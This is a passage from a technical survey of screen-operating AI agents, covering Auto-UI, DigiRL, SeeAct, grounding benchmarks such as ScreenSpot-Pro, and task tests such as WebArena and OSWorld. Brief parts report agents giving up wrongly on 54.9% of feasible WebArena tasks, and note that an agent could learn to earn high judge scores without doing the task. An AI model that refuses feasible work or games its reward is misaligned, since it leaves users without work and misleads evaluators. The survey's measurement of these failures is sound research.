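H_language = LanguageEncoder(X_goal, X_history)

H_screen is a single vector that represents the whole screenshot. A learned matrix, W, converts it to the same length as the text vectors. H_language contains one vector for each token of the goal and the action history.

An attention step then passes information from the image to the text:

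H_attn = Softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V, where Q = H_language and K = V = H′_screen

Here d is the length of the vectors. With many image vectors, attention lets each token give more weight to the relevant ones. The token for "cart", for instance, could give the most weight to the vector for the corner with the cart icon. But Auto-UI has only one image vector, so the softmax always gives it a weight of 1, and every token receives the same image information. By these equations, the attention step can't single out any part of the screen.

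A gate decides how much of the image to mix into each text vector:

λ = Sigmoid(W_l H_language + W_v H_attn)

H = (1 − λ) · H_language + λ · H_attn

The model learns the matrices W_l and W_v, and the sigmoid function keeps the values of λ between 0 and 1. Where λ is 0.25, the combined representation H is three quarters text and one quarter image. The decoder generates the next action from H.

The image encoder works at low resolution. *Android in the Zoo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, reports it as 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, the "Dark theme" switch from the earlier example shrinks from 140 by 100 pixels to about 29 by 9, and small labels become unreadable.

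### The chain of action

Zhang and Zhang's chain of action resembles chain-of-thought prompting but uses actions instead of sentences. The input includes up to eight previous actions, each with its type, the points where the finger touched and left the screen, and any typed text. The model first lists the types of up to four actions, beginning with the current one, and then writes the current action in full. Zhang and Zhang chose the limits of eight and four after trying different lengths on the General subset of Android in the Wild.

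Suppose that the goal is to search for news from Chile and the phone shows its home screen. The model might write this plan, followed by a tap on the search bar:

`gesture, type, enter, gesture`

The plan doesn't specify where to tap or what to type, and it lists both taps and scrolls simply as gestures. It gives much less detail than a plan such as "open Display, then switch on the dark theme".

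### Writing a tap or a scroll as text

In the paper's example of a tap, the touch point and lift point are both [0.7761, 0.7089]. The numbers are fractions of the screen's height and width, in that order. On a phone of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, the harness would tap 766 pixels from the left and 1,863 from the top.

In one example scroll, the finger moves from [0.1898, 0.4477] to [0.8242, 0.4077]. Zhang and Zhang replace these points in the training data with [0.2, 0.5] and [0.8, 0.5], their standard scroll down. Each of the four scroll directions has one standard gesture, while tap coordinates keep four decimal places. They call this coordinate normalization. With it, the model doesn't have to learn small differences that rarely matter. Without it, the average score fell from 74.27% to 70.23%.

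An agent that has learned only these four simplified swipes can't drag a slider to a chosen position, although the original recordings could represent such a movement. The benchmark hardly penalizes this limitation, because it accepts any scroll along the correct axis.

### Results on recorded episodes

Zhang and Zhang trained one model on all five subsets of Android in the Wild, using only a tenth of the training data from the huge GoogleApps subset. They scored the share of actions that matched the recordings and averaged the five results:

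| Agent | Input from the screen | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-UI | Screenshot | 74.27 |
| Behavioral cloning with history | Recognized text and icons | 73.1 |
| GPT-4V | Screenshot with numbered elements | 52.96 |
| PaLM 2 | Text | 39.6 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on 1% of the data | Text | 28.40 |
| ChatGPT | Text | 7.72 |

Auto-UI's lead over behavioral cloning was small and uneven. It scored higher on General, 68.24% to 63.7%, but lower on GoogleApps, 71.37% to 75.7%. When Zhang and Zhang trained a separate model for GoogleApps, it reached 76.45%. A model could therefore match the best earlier agent without a text description of the screen.

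The gaps between Auto-UI and the general language models are harder to interpret, partly because Zhang and Zhang scored those models by a different rule. A language model had to choose the recorded element, while Auto-UI also got credit for a tap whose distance from the recorded tap was within 14% of the screen. Auto-UI was also trained on the recordings, and PaLM 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4V were not.

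Zhang and Zhang suggest that the text-based models did badly because text descriptions lose information. But descriptions also contain information that Auto-UI's image encoder misses. Adding a text description to the screenshot raised the 200-million-parameter version's score from 72.84% to 75.54%, higher than the largest version's score without one. Zhang and Zhang left descriptions out of the standard system because they aren't always available in real apps.

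Auto-UI was better at choosing the type of action than at choosing where to click. On the General subset, it predicted the right type 87% of the time, but its click accuracy was 58%. The low resolution and the single image vector are likely reasons, though the paper doesn't test them separately.

Auto-UI was fast enough for interactive use. The largest version took about 0.65 seconds per action, including image processing, and the 200-million-parameter version took about 0.25 seconds. Llama 2 took 8.5 seconds, but it is a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't show how much time Auto-UI saved by using only the screenshot.

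### How much did history and planning help?

Zhang and Zhang tested the chain of action by removing its parts:

| Version | Average score (%) | General subset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Auto-UI | 74.27 | 68.24 |
| Without the future plan | 73.78 | 67.97 |
| Without the action history | 68.81 | 59.01 |
| Without either | 68.53 | 58.99 |

An appendix to the 2024 version swaps the labels for the plan and the history, but the order shown here matches the main table and the original paper.

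Removing the history lowered the score by 5.5 points, while removing the plan lowered it by only 0.5. The paper lists one score per version and no measure of variation between training runs, so the 0.5-point difference could be due to chance and is weak evidence that planning helped. The plan tested was also very limited, so the result doesn't show whether a more detailed one would help.

The action history had a clear effect, but the test made it unusually reliable. At every step, the model received the previous actions a person had taken, even if it had predicted different ones. An agent on a real phone would receive a history that included its own mistakes.

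The model may also have recognized sequences from training. Zhang and Zhang randomly split the recordings into training and test sets, and many recordings share an instruction. Zhang and colleagues found that the instructions in the two sets had almost the same distribution, which they called a serious data leak. Given a familiar instruction and the actions so far, a model could partly recall the next action without understanding the screen.

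### Does a larger model help?

The three sizes of Auto-UI scored 71.38%, 72.84% and 74.27%, from smallest to largest. Zhang and Zhang conclude that larger models bring little benefit, but the 2.9-point gain from the smallest to the largest is more than twice Auto-UI's lead over behavioral cloning and about six times the effect of the plan.

Auto-UI's largest model had only 700 million parameters in its text half, so the experiment didn't test much larger sizes. *CogAgent* (2023), with 18 billion parameters, scored 76.88% on the same benchmark, though its 65.38% on the General subset was lower than Auto-UI's score. CogAgent also used higher-resolution images and more training data, so size alone may not explain its lead. Later phone agents continued to improve with size, up to 72 billion parameters in *UI-Genie* (2025).

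### Auto-UI on live phones

All of Zhang and Zhang's tests replayed recordings, so a wrong tap had no consequences, as in AutoDroid's test. When other researchers ran Auto-UI on working phones or emulators, it completed fewer than one in five tasks:

| Test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, Android tasks | 15 of 96 (15.6%) |
| *DigiRL*, General | 14.6% |
| *DigiRL*, Web Shopping | 17.7% |
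| *ClickAgent*, General and Web Shopping | 17.2% |

These figures come from *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), and *ClickAgent* (2024), whose researchers judged every run by hand. The tests used different tasks and ways of judging success, so their agreement makes the low result more credible. Errors accumulate over the steps of a live task, and websites had changed since the recordings.

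The largest Auto-UI matched more recorded actions than the 200-million-parameter version, but in Pan and colleagues' live tests it completed almost no tasks, while the smaller one completed some. The score that Zhang and Zhang used to compare model sizes therefore ranked these two versions in the opposite order from live task completion. It also understated the gap between Auto-UI and CogAgent. CogAgent led by only 2.6 points on the recordings but completed 38.5% of Bai and colleagues' live shopping tasks, more than twice Auto-UI's share.

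Pan and colleagues judged about 36% of the human demonstrations they checked to be failures. Some contractors had stopped too early, done the wrong task or entered the wrong details. A model that copied the actions in these failed demonstrations would still score well.

### Android in the Zoo: recording what an action did

Auto-UI's history might include a tap at certain coordinates, but not which button was there or what the tap changed. Zhang and colleagues proposed adding this information in words. Their method, chain-of-action-thought, uses a description of the screen, reasoning about what to do next, a description of the next action (such as "click on the shopping cart icon"), and an account of what that action achieved.

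The researchers built a dataset from Android in the Wild. They first checked 7,180 episodes and found that 5,147 had completed their task. Of 15 recordings for "check the settings for the spotify app", 13 never opened Spotify. They kept one successful episode for each instruction, which left 2,504 episodes with 18,643 screens. GPT-4V wrote the descriptions and reasoning, and people checked them against the recorded actions.

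Zhang and colleagues first tried the method as a prompt, without training, on 50 episodes. GPT-4V chose 62.8% of actions correctly when given a chain of past actions. With chain-of-action-thought, it scored 73.5% in the paper's main table and about 71.5% in the appendix.

They then trained the 200-million-parameter Auto-UI from its initial weights on 1,998 of the new episodes and tested it on the other 506. The table gives their results in percent. "Progress" is how far through an episode the model got before its first error.

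| Addition to Auto-UI | Correct actions | Correct taps | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.46 | 12.72 | 6.59 |
| Screen description as input | 39.33 | 20.21 | 10.71 |
| Result of the previous action as input | 48.35 | 29.39 | 14.06 |
| Reasoning and action description as output | 36.91 | 28.85 | 11.96 |
| Previous result as input, reasoning and action description as output | 47.69 | 32.20 | 14.51 |

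Even without any additions, the score was less than half the 72.84% that this size of Auto-UI reached on the original benchmark. The new test shared no instructions with the training set, but the model also had far fewer episodes to learn from, so the leak can't explain the whole drop.

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the result of the previous action. This raised the accuracy of the decision to stop from 60.12% to 79.17%, presumably because the model could better tell what it had already done. By itself, having the model write out its reasoning and the next action added only 2.5 points. When it wrote only the reasoning, its score fell to 32.68%.

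However, the account of the previous result may have given Auto-UI information about the current screen as well as a memory of the last step. GPT-4V wrote the account after seeing the screenshots from before and after the action, and Auto-UI must choose its next action from the later one. The account could therefore name things on the current screen that Auto-UI's low-resolution encoder couldn't read. On a live phone, another model would have to write these accounts as the agent worked, and it could make mistakes.

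### DigiRL: learning from live attempts

Pan and colleagues also trained Auto-UI on its own live attempts. They let it try 560 practice tasks, had another model judge which steps helped, and fine-tuned it on those steps. This method, called filtered behavioral cloning, raised the number of completed test tasks from 15 to 26 out of 96. Fine-tuning on all the attempts raised it to only about 19.

DigiRL extended this idea with reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues started from the 200-million-parameter Auto-UI and kept its image encoder frozen. They ran up to 64 Android emulators at once, using real websites that could show pop-ups or fail to load. After each attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether the agent had completed the task, and the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure.

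The system learns two estimates from these attempts. V_task(c) is the agent's chance of completing task c, and V(sₕ) is its chance of success from the situation at step h. The system uses V_task to find the most informative attempts:

A_task = r − V_task(c)

A successful attempt scores 0.8 if the agent had an estimated 20% chance of success, but only 0.1 if it had a 90% chance. Favoring high scores keeps training focused on tasks the agent is just learning to do.

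The system then scores each step within the chosen attempts. For a step before the last one, the formula is

Aₕ = γᴴ⁻ʰ r + (1 − γᴴ⁻ʰ r)(V(sₕ₊₁) − V(sₕ))

H is the step limit, and γ controls how much credit an earlier step receives for eventual success. In a failed attempt, r is 0, so only the change in the estimated chance of success remains. A tap that raises that chance from 30% to 50% scores 0.2. The system keeps steps that score above 1/H, which is 0.1 for a task with a ten-step limit. It would therefore keep this tap even though the attempt failed.

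Finally, the system fine-tunes the agent to make the kept actions more likely by minimizing

L = −E[log π(a | s, c)]

where the average E covers only those actions. This is imitation, as in the original Auto-UI training, but the agent imitates the better parts of its own attempts instead of human recordings.

Bai and colleagues tested the agents on 96 General tasks and 96 shopping tasks that were not in the training set. The table shows the share completed, in percent:

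| Agent | General | Web Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-UI | 14.6 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4V with the AppAgent harness | 17.7 | 8.3 |
| CogAgent | 25.0 | 38.5 |
| Filtered behavioral cloning, with continued live practice | 61.5 | 57.8 |
| DigiRL, with previously collected attempts only | 62.8 | 45.8 |
| DigiRL, with continued live practice | 71.9 | 67.2 |

Both DigiRL versions used about 1,500 attempts per subset, far fewer than the recordings in Android in the Wild. Filtered behavioral cloning brought most of the improvement, and DigiRL's formulas added about 10 points on each subset, so the attempts themselves seem to have mattered more than the formulas.

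Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so the agent could have learned to earn high scores without completing the task. This is unlikely to explain the gains, because human ratings differed from the automatic success rates by less than 3 points for almost all the agents.

The shopping set covered only five websites and three operations: opening a site, searching it and selecting a result. Training and test tasks often had the same form, such as "Go to costco.com" and then a search for a product. The 67.2% success rate is therefore little evidence of how well Auto-UI would perform in unfamiliar apps.

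Training on live attempts helped most with recovery from mistakes. In one run, the original Auto-UI had to find the In-N-Out restaurant menu, but it opened voice input by accident and stayed there until it ran out of steps. On bestbuy.com, DigiRL learned to return from a wrong page and search again, while Auto-UI got stuck. Human recordings rarely show how to leave such a page, because people seldom reach one by mistake.

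The improvement could also fade as websites changed. Bai and colleagues trained a shopping agent on attempts from June 1 to 3, 2024. From June 7 to 11, they compared a frozen copy of the agent with one that kept training on new attempts. The frozen copy gradually got worse, while the other maintained its performance.

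## 2023 to 2025: General vision models and the problem of where to click

Auto-UI, which learned from recordings of phone use, chose the type of action far more reliably than the place to click. In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Without any training on recorded tasks, GPT-4V could describe a sensible next step from a screenshot of an unfamiliar website, but it often couldn't identify where on the screen to click.

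### SeeAct: the right action without a target

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, measured this gap with a web agent, SeeAct. GPT-4V receives the task, the previous actions and a screenshot, and describes its next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a car rental site. A second stage then has to match the description to an element of the page.

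The screenshot of one page took 1,445 tokens, while its HTML took 186,490. GPT-4V also used its general knowledge to supply the airport code for Los Cabos and to propose correcting a phone number that a site had rejected because of its format.

Zheng and colleagues compared three automatic ways to find the target. In one, GPT-4V wrote the element's text and type, and a program searched the page for a match. In another, the ranking model from Mind2Web selected 50 candidates, and GPT-4V chose among them from their HTML. The last drew numbered boxes around the candidates on the screenshot. For comparison, a person read GPT-4V's description and picked the element it meant. The table shows the percentage of correct steps on recorded Mind2Web tasks, with 30 tasks in each column:

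| How SeeAct found the target | New tasks | New websites | New kinds of website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and type of the element | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| Numbered boxes on the screenshot | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| Multiple choice from HTML | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| A person | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

On 90 tasks on live websites, SeeAct completed 51.1% when a person did the grounding and 37.8% with the multiple-choice method. Text-only GPT-4 completed 13.3%. Grounding errors therefore caused SeeAct to fail about 12 more of the 90 tasks, and the effect was greater on longer tasks.

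The figure for human grounding is probably a little high, because a person can work out which element a vague description refers to when no program could. Even with that help, almost half the tasks failed, so GPT-4V's choice of actions was also a serious limit. The best automatic method needed the page's HTML, and most desktop programs have no HTML.

### Numbered labels on the image

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, had proposed a way for GPT-4V to identify an object in an image without giving its coordinates. A segmentation model, which divides an image into regions, outlines the objects, and a program draws a number on each one. GPT-4V answers with a number, and the program looks up the matching region. The program labels the smallest regions first and keeps later labels off them, so that the number for a table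 doesn't land on a cup.

When asked to find 177 objects described in words, GPT-4V scored 25.7% by writing coordinates and 86.4% by naming a mark. The coordinates had to define a whole box that closely overlapped the correct one, which is harder than clicking somewhere inside the object. The test images were photographs, which usually contain far fewer objects than a web page. Two open models that Yang and colleagues tried could hardly interpret the marks.

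*AppAgent* (2023) brought numbered labels to phones. Its agent, which also ran on GPT-4V, tapped an element by giving its number and needed no access to the app's internal functions. It could not make multi-touch or irregular gestures. *AppAgent v2* (2024) supplemented the phone's interface data with text recognition and a detection model, so it could also label elements missing from that data. Even with numbered labels, GPT-4V in AppAgent's harness completed fewer than one in five tasks in the DigiRL tests.

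On web pages, the method often failed at the last step, choosing the label. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V had described the right action but given the wrong label. In 54 of them, the target had no label, and GPT-4V made one up instead of answering that there was none. In the other 46, it identified the target but chose the wrong label, an easy mistake when dozens of boxes are close together.

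### Why small targets are hard

Many vision models shrink a screenshot before processing it. Suppose that a screen is 3,840 pixels wide and 2,160 high, and the agent has to click an icon that is 20 pixels on each side. If the harness shrinks the screenshot to a width of 1,280 pixels, the icon's width becomes

20 × 1,280 / 3,840 ≈ 6.7 pixels

The icon had 400 pixels and now has about 44, which may be too few to tell a printer from a folder. An image encoder typically cuts the picture into square patches. If each patch is 14 pixels wide, the icon fills less than a quarter of one, and the rest of the patch contains whatever is next to the icon.

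The model also has to be precise, because a click misses the icon if it lands more than 10 pixels, or 0.26% of the screen's width, to the left or right of the centre. If the model writes positions as fractions of that width with two decimals, its possible clicks are about 38 pixels apart, so it may be unable to hit the icon even if it recognizes it.

CogAgent, from December 2023, addressed the loss of detail by using two image encoders, one for images of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Auto-UI used, and one for images of 1,120 by 1,120. At the higher resolution, the "Dark theme" switch from the earlier phone example measures about 145 by 47 pixels instead of 29 by 9, but the icon on the large monitor is still only about 6 pixels wide.

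When Zheng and colleagues ran CogAgent on Mind2Web without further training, it got between 13.4% and 17.6% of steps right, less than half of SeeAct's score. The test also required CogAgent to choose the action, so it doesn't show how well the encoder located elements on the page.

### Training on descriptions and coordinates

Another remedy was to train a model specifically for grounding. Each training example consists of a screenshot, a phrase such as "Find Your Truck", and the position of the matching element. Such examples can be collected easily from web pages, because the browser provides the text and position of each element. The model learns to write the position as text, as Auto-UI did.

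SeeClick, from January 2024, was an early model trained to find where to click on a screen. UGround and OS-Atlas followed in October 2024 with much more training data. UGround was trained on about 10 million elements, mostly from web pages, and OS-Atlas on more than 13 million from web, desktop and phone screens.

SeeClick's developers also created ScreenSpot, a test with 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). Each instruction specifies one target, and an answer is correct if the predicted click falls inside the target's box. The test therefore measures grounding and requires almost no planning.

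SeeClick scored 53.4%. *GAIR* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison in which OS-Atlas-7B scored 85.1% and UGround-V1-7B 86.3%. *GroundAnything* reported 95.60% in September 2026 on ScreenSpot-V2, which corrects mistakes in the original labels. That score leaves little room for improvement.

In *ScreenSpot-Pro*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) object that ScreenSpot's images are often cropped from larger screens, which makes the targets unrealistically big, at an average of 2.01% of the image. For their own test, people with at least five years' experience of a program captured full screens during their normal work, marked a target and wrote an instruction for it. The test has 1,581 instructions covering 23 professional applications, such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, and three operating systems. Its largest screenshots measure 5,120 by 2,880 pixels, according to *GUI-Libra* (2026).

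The average ScreenSpot-Pro target fills 0.07% of the screenshot. On the monitor in the example above, that would be a square 76 pixels wide, so the 20-pixel icon would be a hard case even here. These were some of the first scores, in percent:

| Model | All targets | Targets with text | Icons without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9 | 28.1 | 4.0 |
| UGround (7B) | 16.5 | 25.0 | 2.8 |
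| CogAgent (18B) | 7.7 | 12.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| SeeClick (7B) | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

OS-Atlas-7B is a version of Qwen2-VL-7B with extra training, so the training on positions probably explains most of the rise from 1.6% to 18.9%. That training helped much less with icons. Li and colleagues note that symbols in professional software have specialized meanings that rarely appear in web data, and that a toolbar may have too many functions to label in words. Scores also depended on the language of the instruction. With Chinese instructions, OS-Atlas-7B fell only to 16.8%, but UGround fell to 7.7%.

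### Zooming in

A harness can also enlarge the target without new training. In Li and colleagues' ReGround method, the grounding model guesses a location on the whole screenshot, the harness crops the area around it, and the model guesses again on the crop. With crops of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, this raised OS-Atlas-7B's score from 18.9% to 40.2%. Narrowing the view in three rounds did worse, at about 32%. The best crop size depended on the model. With crops of 512 by 512 pixels, OS-Atlas-7B scored only 25.1%, because such a small crop often leaves out the surroundings that identify a button.

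ReGround can't recover if its first guess is in the wrong part of the screen. When asked to delete a file, it zoomed in on a code editor in the background. ScreenSeekeR, also from Li and colleagues, has GPT-4o suggest where to look. For the same task, GPT-4o proposed the open file window and then the bar at its top, and OS-Atlas-7B found the button there. This combination scored 48.1%, although GPT-4o could locate almost nothing by itself.

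Zooming continued to help stronger models. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) reports gains of 13.9 to 25.2 points on ScreenSpot-Pro for three models. With Qwen3-VL, accuracy on icons in engineering software rose from 14.1% to 40.6%.

*GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) measured how zooming in affected the accuracy of Indeed-UI-32B, a model built for grounding. The model scored 73.69% from the full screenshot and 82.67% after a second pass on a crop half as wide and half as high. The second pass corrected 184 answers but made 42 correct ones wrong.

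Their system treats disagreement between the two looks as a warning. If both positions lie within 1% of the screen's width and height, it accepts the second position. Otherwise it queries a second model, and if the answers still conflict, it requests a new prediction from a crop containing all the candidates. Of the 1,191 answers the system accepted immediately, 9.8% were wrong, compared with 40.3% of the 390 it checked further. The final score was 85.33%, even though the second model was smaller and less accurate than the first.

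### Scores up to late 2026

General models improved faster than the specialists. This table shows how scores on ScreenSpot-Pro changed, with the date of the source that reports each:

| Reported | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o | 0.8 |
| April 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9 |
| April 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B guided by GPT-4o | 48.1 |
| February 2026 | POINTS-GUI-G-8B, a grounding specialist | 59.9 |
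| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 72.7 |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.3 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 92.7 |
| October 2026 | GPT-5.5 with repeated cropping | 87.9 |
| November 2026 | GroundCascade, with two specialists | 85.3 |

The February scores come from *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026), and the GPT-5.5 score comes from a comparison in *MHVF* (2026). The three September scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which states that the models used no tools on this test. GPT-6 Astra therefore reached the highest score here without a harness that cropped the image.

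Icons remained harder than text for the smaller models. In office software, POINTS-GUI-G-8B found 88.7% of the text targets and 62.3% of the icons.

### One model or two?

SeeAct's results suggested splitting the work between a strong general model that plans and a specialist that finds the target. Two systems from 2025 took this approach. In Agent S2, the planner sends a description of the target to one of several grounding specialists, including one for images and one for selecting text. In GTA1, the planner proposes several actions, a judge model picks one, and a separately trained model supplies the coordinates.

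The split lets a developer replace either part without retraining the other. ScreenSeekeR showed that a planner can be useful even if it can barely click accurately by itself. Wei and colleagues used several small GUI models as specialists and had a general model weigh their answers. The combined system scored 91.0% on ScreenSpot, compared with 89.5% for the best single model in their comparison. But the general model was much less reliable when the specialists disagreed. On another grounding test, it chose correctly 87.0% of the time when two specialists were right and 56.8% when only one was.

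The drawback of using a separate grounding model is that the planner gives it only a short description of the target. "The small grey icon next to the ruler" may fit several icons, and the grounding model usually isn't given the purpose of the click. A single model can use the whole task to choose between them, and it needs only one call per step.

The 2026 results favour a single model when the developer can use one of the strongest. GPT-6 Astra scored more than seven points higher on ScreenSpot-Pro than the best combination of specialists that Phoulady and Phoulady tested, so a separate grounding model would probably now make its clicks worse. The benchmark specifies the target in advance, so this comparison covers only grounding and doesn't show whether a model trained on whole computer tasks plans better than a general one.

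Results on a phone-task leaderboard, by contrast, seem to favor using a separate grounding model, but the comparison is uneven. On Wizwand's *GUI Agent Interaction on MobileWorld GUI-Only*, as of April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro completed 55.6% of tasks with a separate grounding model, UI-Ins-7B, while the best single model listed completed 26.3%. The list doesn't include Gemini 3 Pro making its own clicks, and most of the single models are much smaller or older. Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 47.8% with the same grounding model, so the choice of planner clearly affected the result.

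Separate grounding models still make sense for developers who need small or open models, and these developers can lower their costs by calling a smaller model first. Phoulady and Phoulady had an 8-billion-parameter model answer first and called a 32-billion-parameter model only for doubtful cases. This cut calls to the larger model by 74% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

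## 2023 to 2026: Tests that check whether the task was done

ScreenSpot-Pro scores single clicks, and Android in the Wild compares each action with a recording. An agent can do well on both and still rarely finish a task, because a task takes many steps and one mistake can ruin it. Starting in 2023, researchers built tests that run an agent in real software and then check the result.

### From single steps to whole tasks

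Auto-UI matched 68.24% of the recorded actions on the General subset of Android in the Wild, where an episode has about nine screens. If its errors were independent, the share of episodes without any error would be

0.6824⁹ ≈ 0.032

or roughly 3%. In practice errors cluster, because some episodes are harder than others. Suppose that a model gets 90% of the actions right in half of the episodes and 46.5% in the other half. Its average is still about 68%, but it completes about 19% of the episodes without an error.

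The 3% figure probably underestimates the share of finished tasks. Even an exact count of error-free episodes would differ from that share, because replay counts valid alternative actions as errors and a live agent can recover from a real mistake, for instance by pressing the back button.

In replay, however, the agent doesn't face the consequences of its wrong actions. Auto-UI scored 14.6% on DigiRL's live General tasks, which is far closer to 3% than to 68%, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

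### Websites and phones that a program can inspect

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and the management pages of an online store. They filled the copies with data from real sites and ran them on their own machines, so the pages stayed the same for every agent and a script could reset them.

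WebArena has 812 tasks. Some ask for information, and the checker compares the agent's answer with a reference. Depending on the task, the answer must be identical to the reference, contain certain words, or have the same meaning in GPT-4's judgment.

Other tasks require the agent to change something on a site. In one, the agent has to ask on the forum whether the user needs a car in NYC. A program finds the latest post and checks that its address contains `/f/nyc`, the New York forum, and that its text contains "a car in NYC". The agent can reach the forum by any route. But the check could wrongly raise an agent's score by passing a post that read "Nobody needs a car in NYC", or wrongly lower it by failing one that asked about "a car in New York City".

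AndroidWorld applies the same idea to an emulated phone. Before each task, a program restores the apps and sets the clock to the same minute of October 15, 2023. It also picks random details, such as the title and time of a calendar event that the agent must create. Afterwards it usually reads the app's files or database to check the result, such as whether the event exists. Some two-part tasks give half credit for completing one part, such as turning on WiFi without opening the requested app.

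The random details can change the result. Rawles and colleagues ran the same agent 20 times on each of several tasks. With one fixed set of details, the agent never managed to add an expense or edit a note, but with varied details it sometimes succeeded. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that AndroidWorld has no automated check that every random combination produces a task that can be done. An impossible task would lower any agent's score.

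### An OSWorld task: deleting Amazon's cookies

OSWorld, from April 2024, tests agents in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and programs. The testing software can restore the machine from a snapshot after each run, so an agent can't do lasting damage. Most of the 369 tasks come from forums, tutorials and similar sources, and many begin with files or programs already open.

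In one task, the agent has to delete the cookies that Amazon has stored in the Chrome browser. The harness first restores the machine and sets it up from a configuration file. The agent then works until it declares the task done, declares it impossible or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments.

The checking script uses a getter function to retrieve Chrome's cookie data from the virtual machine and an evaluator function to test whether Amazon's cookies are gone. It ignores the steps the agent took and whether the agent claimed success.

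Such a check can miss side effects. An agent that erased every cookie, not just Amazon's, would pass, even though the user would have to log in again on other sites. *OSWorld* acknowledges that its developers found no efficient way to detect hidden side effects. Its scores can therefore be too high if success includes leaving everything else unchanged.

To check an edited spreadsheet, the script usually compares the saved file with a correct version or inspects particular settings. To check a draft email, it reads the text in the open window. The developers wrote 134 evaluator functions and spent about two hours per task on the checks.

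### The first results

| Test | Best agent in the first experiments | Agent's success rate | People's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-4 | 14.41% | 78.24% |
| AndroidWorld | M3A with GPT-4 Turbo | 30.6% | 80.0% |
| OSWorld | GPT-4 with the accessibility tree | 12.24% | 72.36% |

The people in the OSWorld test were computer science students who had not used the programs before. They completed between 70% and 75% of the tasks in each group. No agent completed more than 8% of the tasks that involved several applications, and the best agent working from screenshots alone completed 5.80% of all tasks.

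Thirty of the 369 OSWorld tasks are impossible, for instance because they ask for a feature that does not exist, and an agent earns the point for these by declaring failure. An agent that immediately gave up on every task would therefore score 8.1%. Only five of the 26 combinations of model and input in the paper scored higher.

WebArena also includes impossible tasks. When one sentence in the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, the model wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the possible ones. Without that sentence, its overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, although it recognized fewer of the impossible tasks.

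People score below 100% partly because of carelessness. Zhou and colleagues found that half of the human failures came from misreading the request (such as giving the travel distance when asked for the travel time), giving an incomplete answer or leaving the work unfinished.

### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

A test that checks the final state has to recognize every acceptable result. OSWorld's developers spent more than 400 hours on checks before its release, but users still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. About ten people worked for roughly two months to fix them, according to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) by XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark.

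Some tasks depended on live websites that had changed their layout, removed a feature or started blocking automated visitors. In others, the set-up failed because the harness sent its first keystrokes before a program had finished loading.

The checkers also rejected valid work. One task asked the agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which had an empty line between them. An agent could reasonably change that line's spacing or leave it alone, and the repaired test accepts both. Another task asked the agent to change the background in VS Code, a code editor. The developers had marked this task as impossible, but an agent could do it by installing an extension.

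The team mostly changed the checkers and left the tasks alone. Broken tasks and strict checkers had made the old scores too low, so part of any rise between the original test and OSWorld-Verified may come from the repairs. Some new checkers allow small differences in color or formatting, which could also raise scores by accepting a few wrong results.

The repairs also dealt with the altered versions of the test that groups had begun to run. For the verified list, XLANG Lab now either runs submitted agents itself or reviews the records of trusted institutions. The number of tasks can still vary. According to *OSWorld*'s website, testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, which reduces the total to 361.

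### Equal steps and equal tools

A success rate also depends on how many actions the agent may take. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists several models at three limits:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
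| OpenAI's o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 20 points from the lowest step limit to the highest. At 15 steps it scored below Claude Sonnet 4 at 50 steps, so comparing those two scores without considering the limits would rank the older model first. A low limit makes an agent look worse if it works slowly or needs extra steps to recover from mistakes.

More steps did not always raise scores. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.5 points lower with 100 steps than with 50, but each score comes from a single run. For entries with several runs, the standard deviation reached 2.2 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

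Scores also depend on the agent's tools and how many attempts it gets. The leaderboard records whether an agent could run code, read the accessibility tree or make several attempts at a task. Agent S3, a system built around GPT-5, scored 62.6% with one attempt per task and 69.9% when it made ten attempts and selected one, so the higher score overstates what a user would get from a single run.

These differences in set-up make the steep rise in OSWorld-Verified scores after 2025 harder to interpret. A fair comparison needs the same test version, step limit, tools and number of attempts.

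### When a failed run was not a failure

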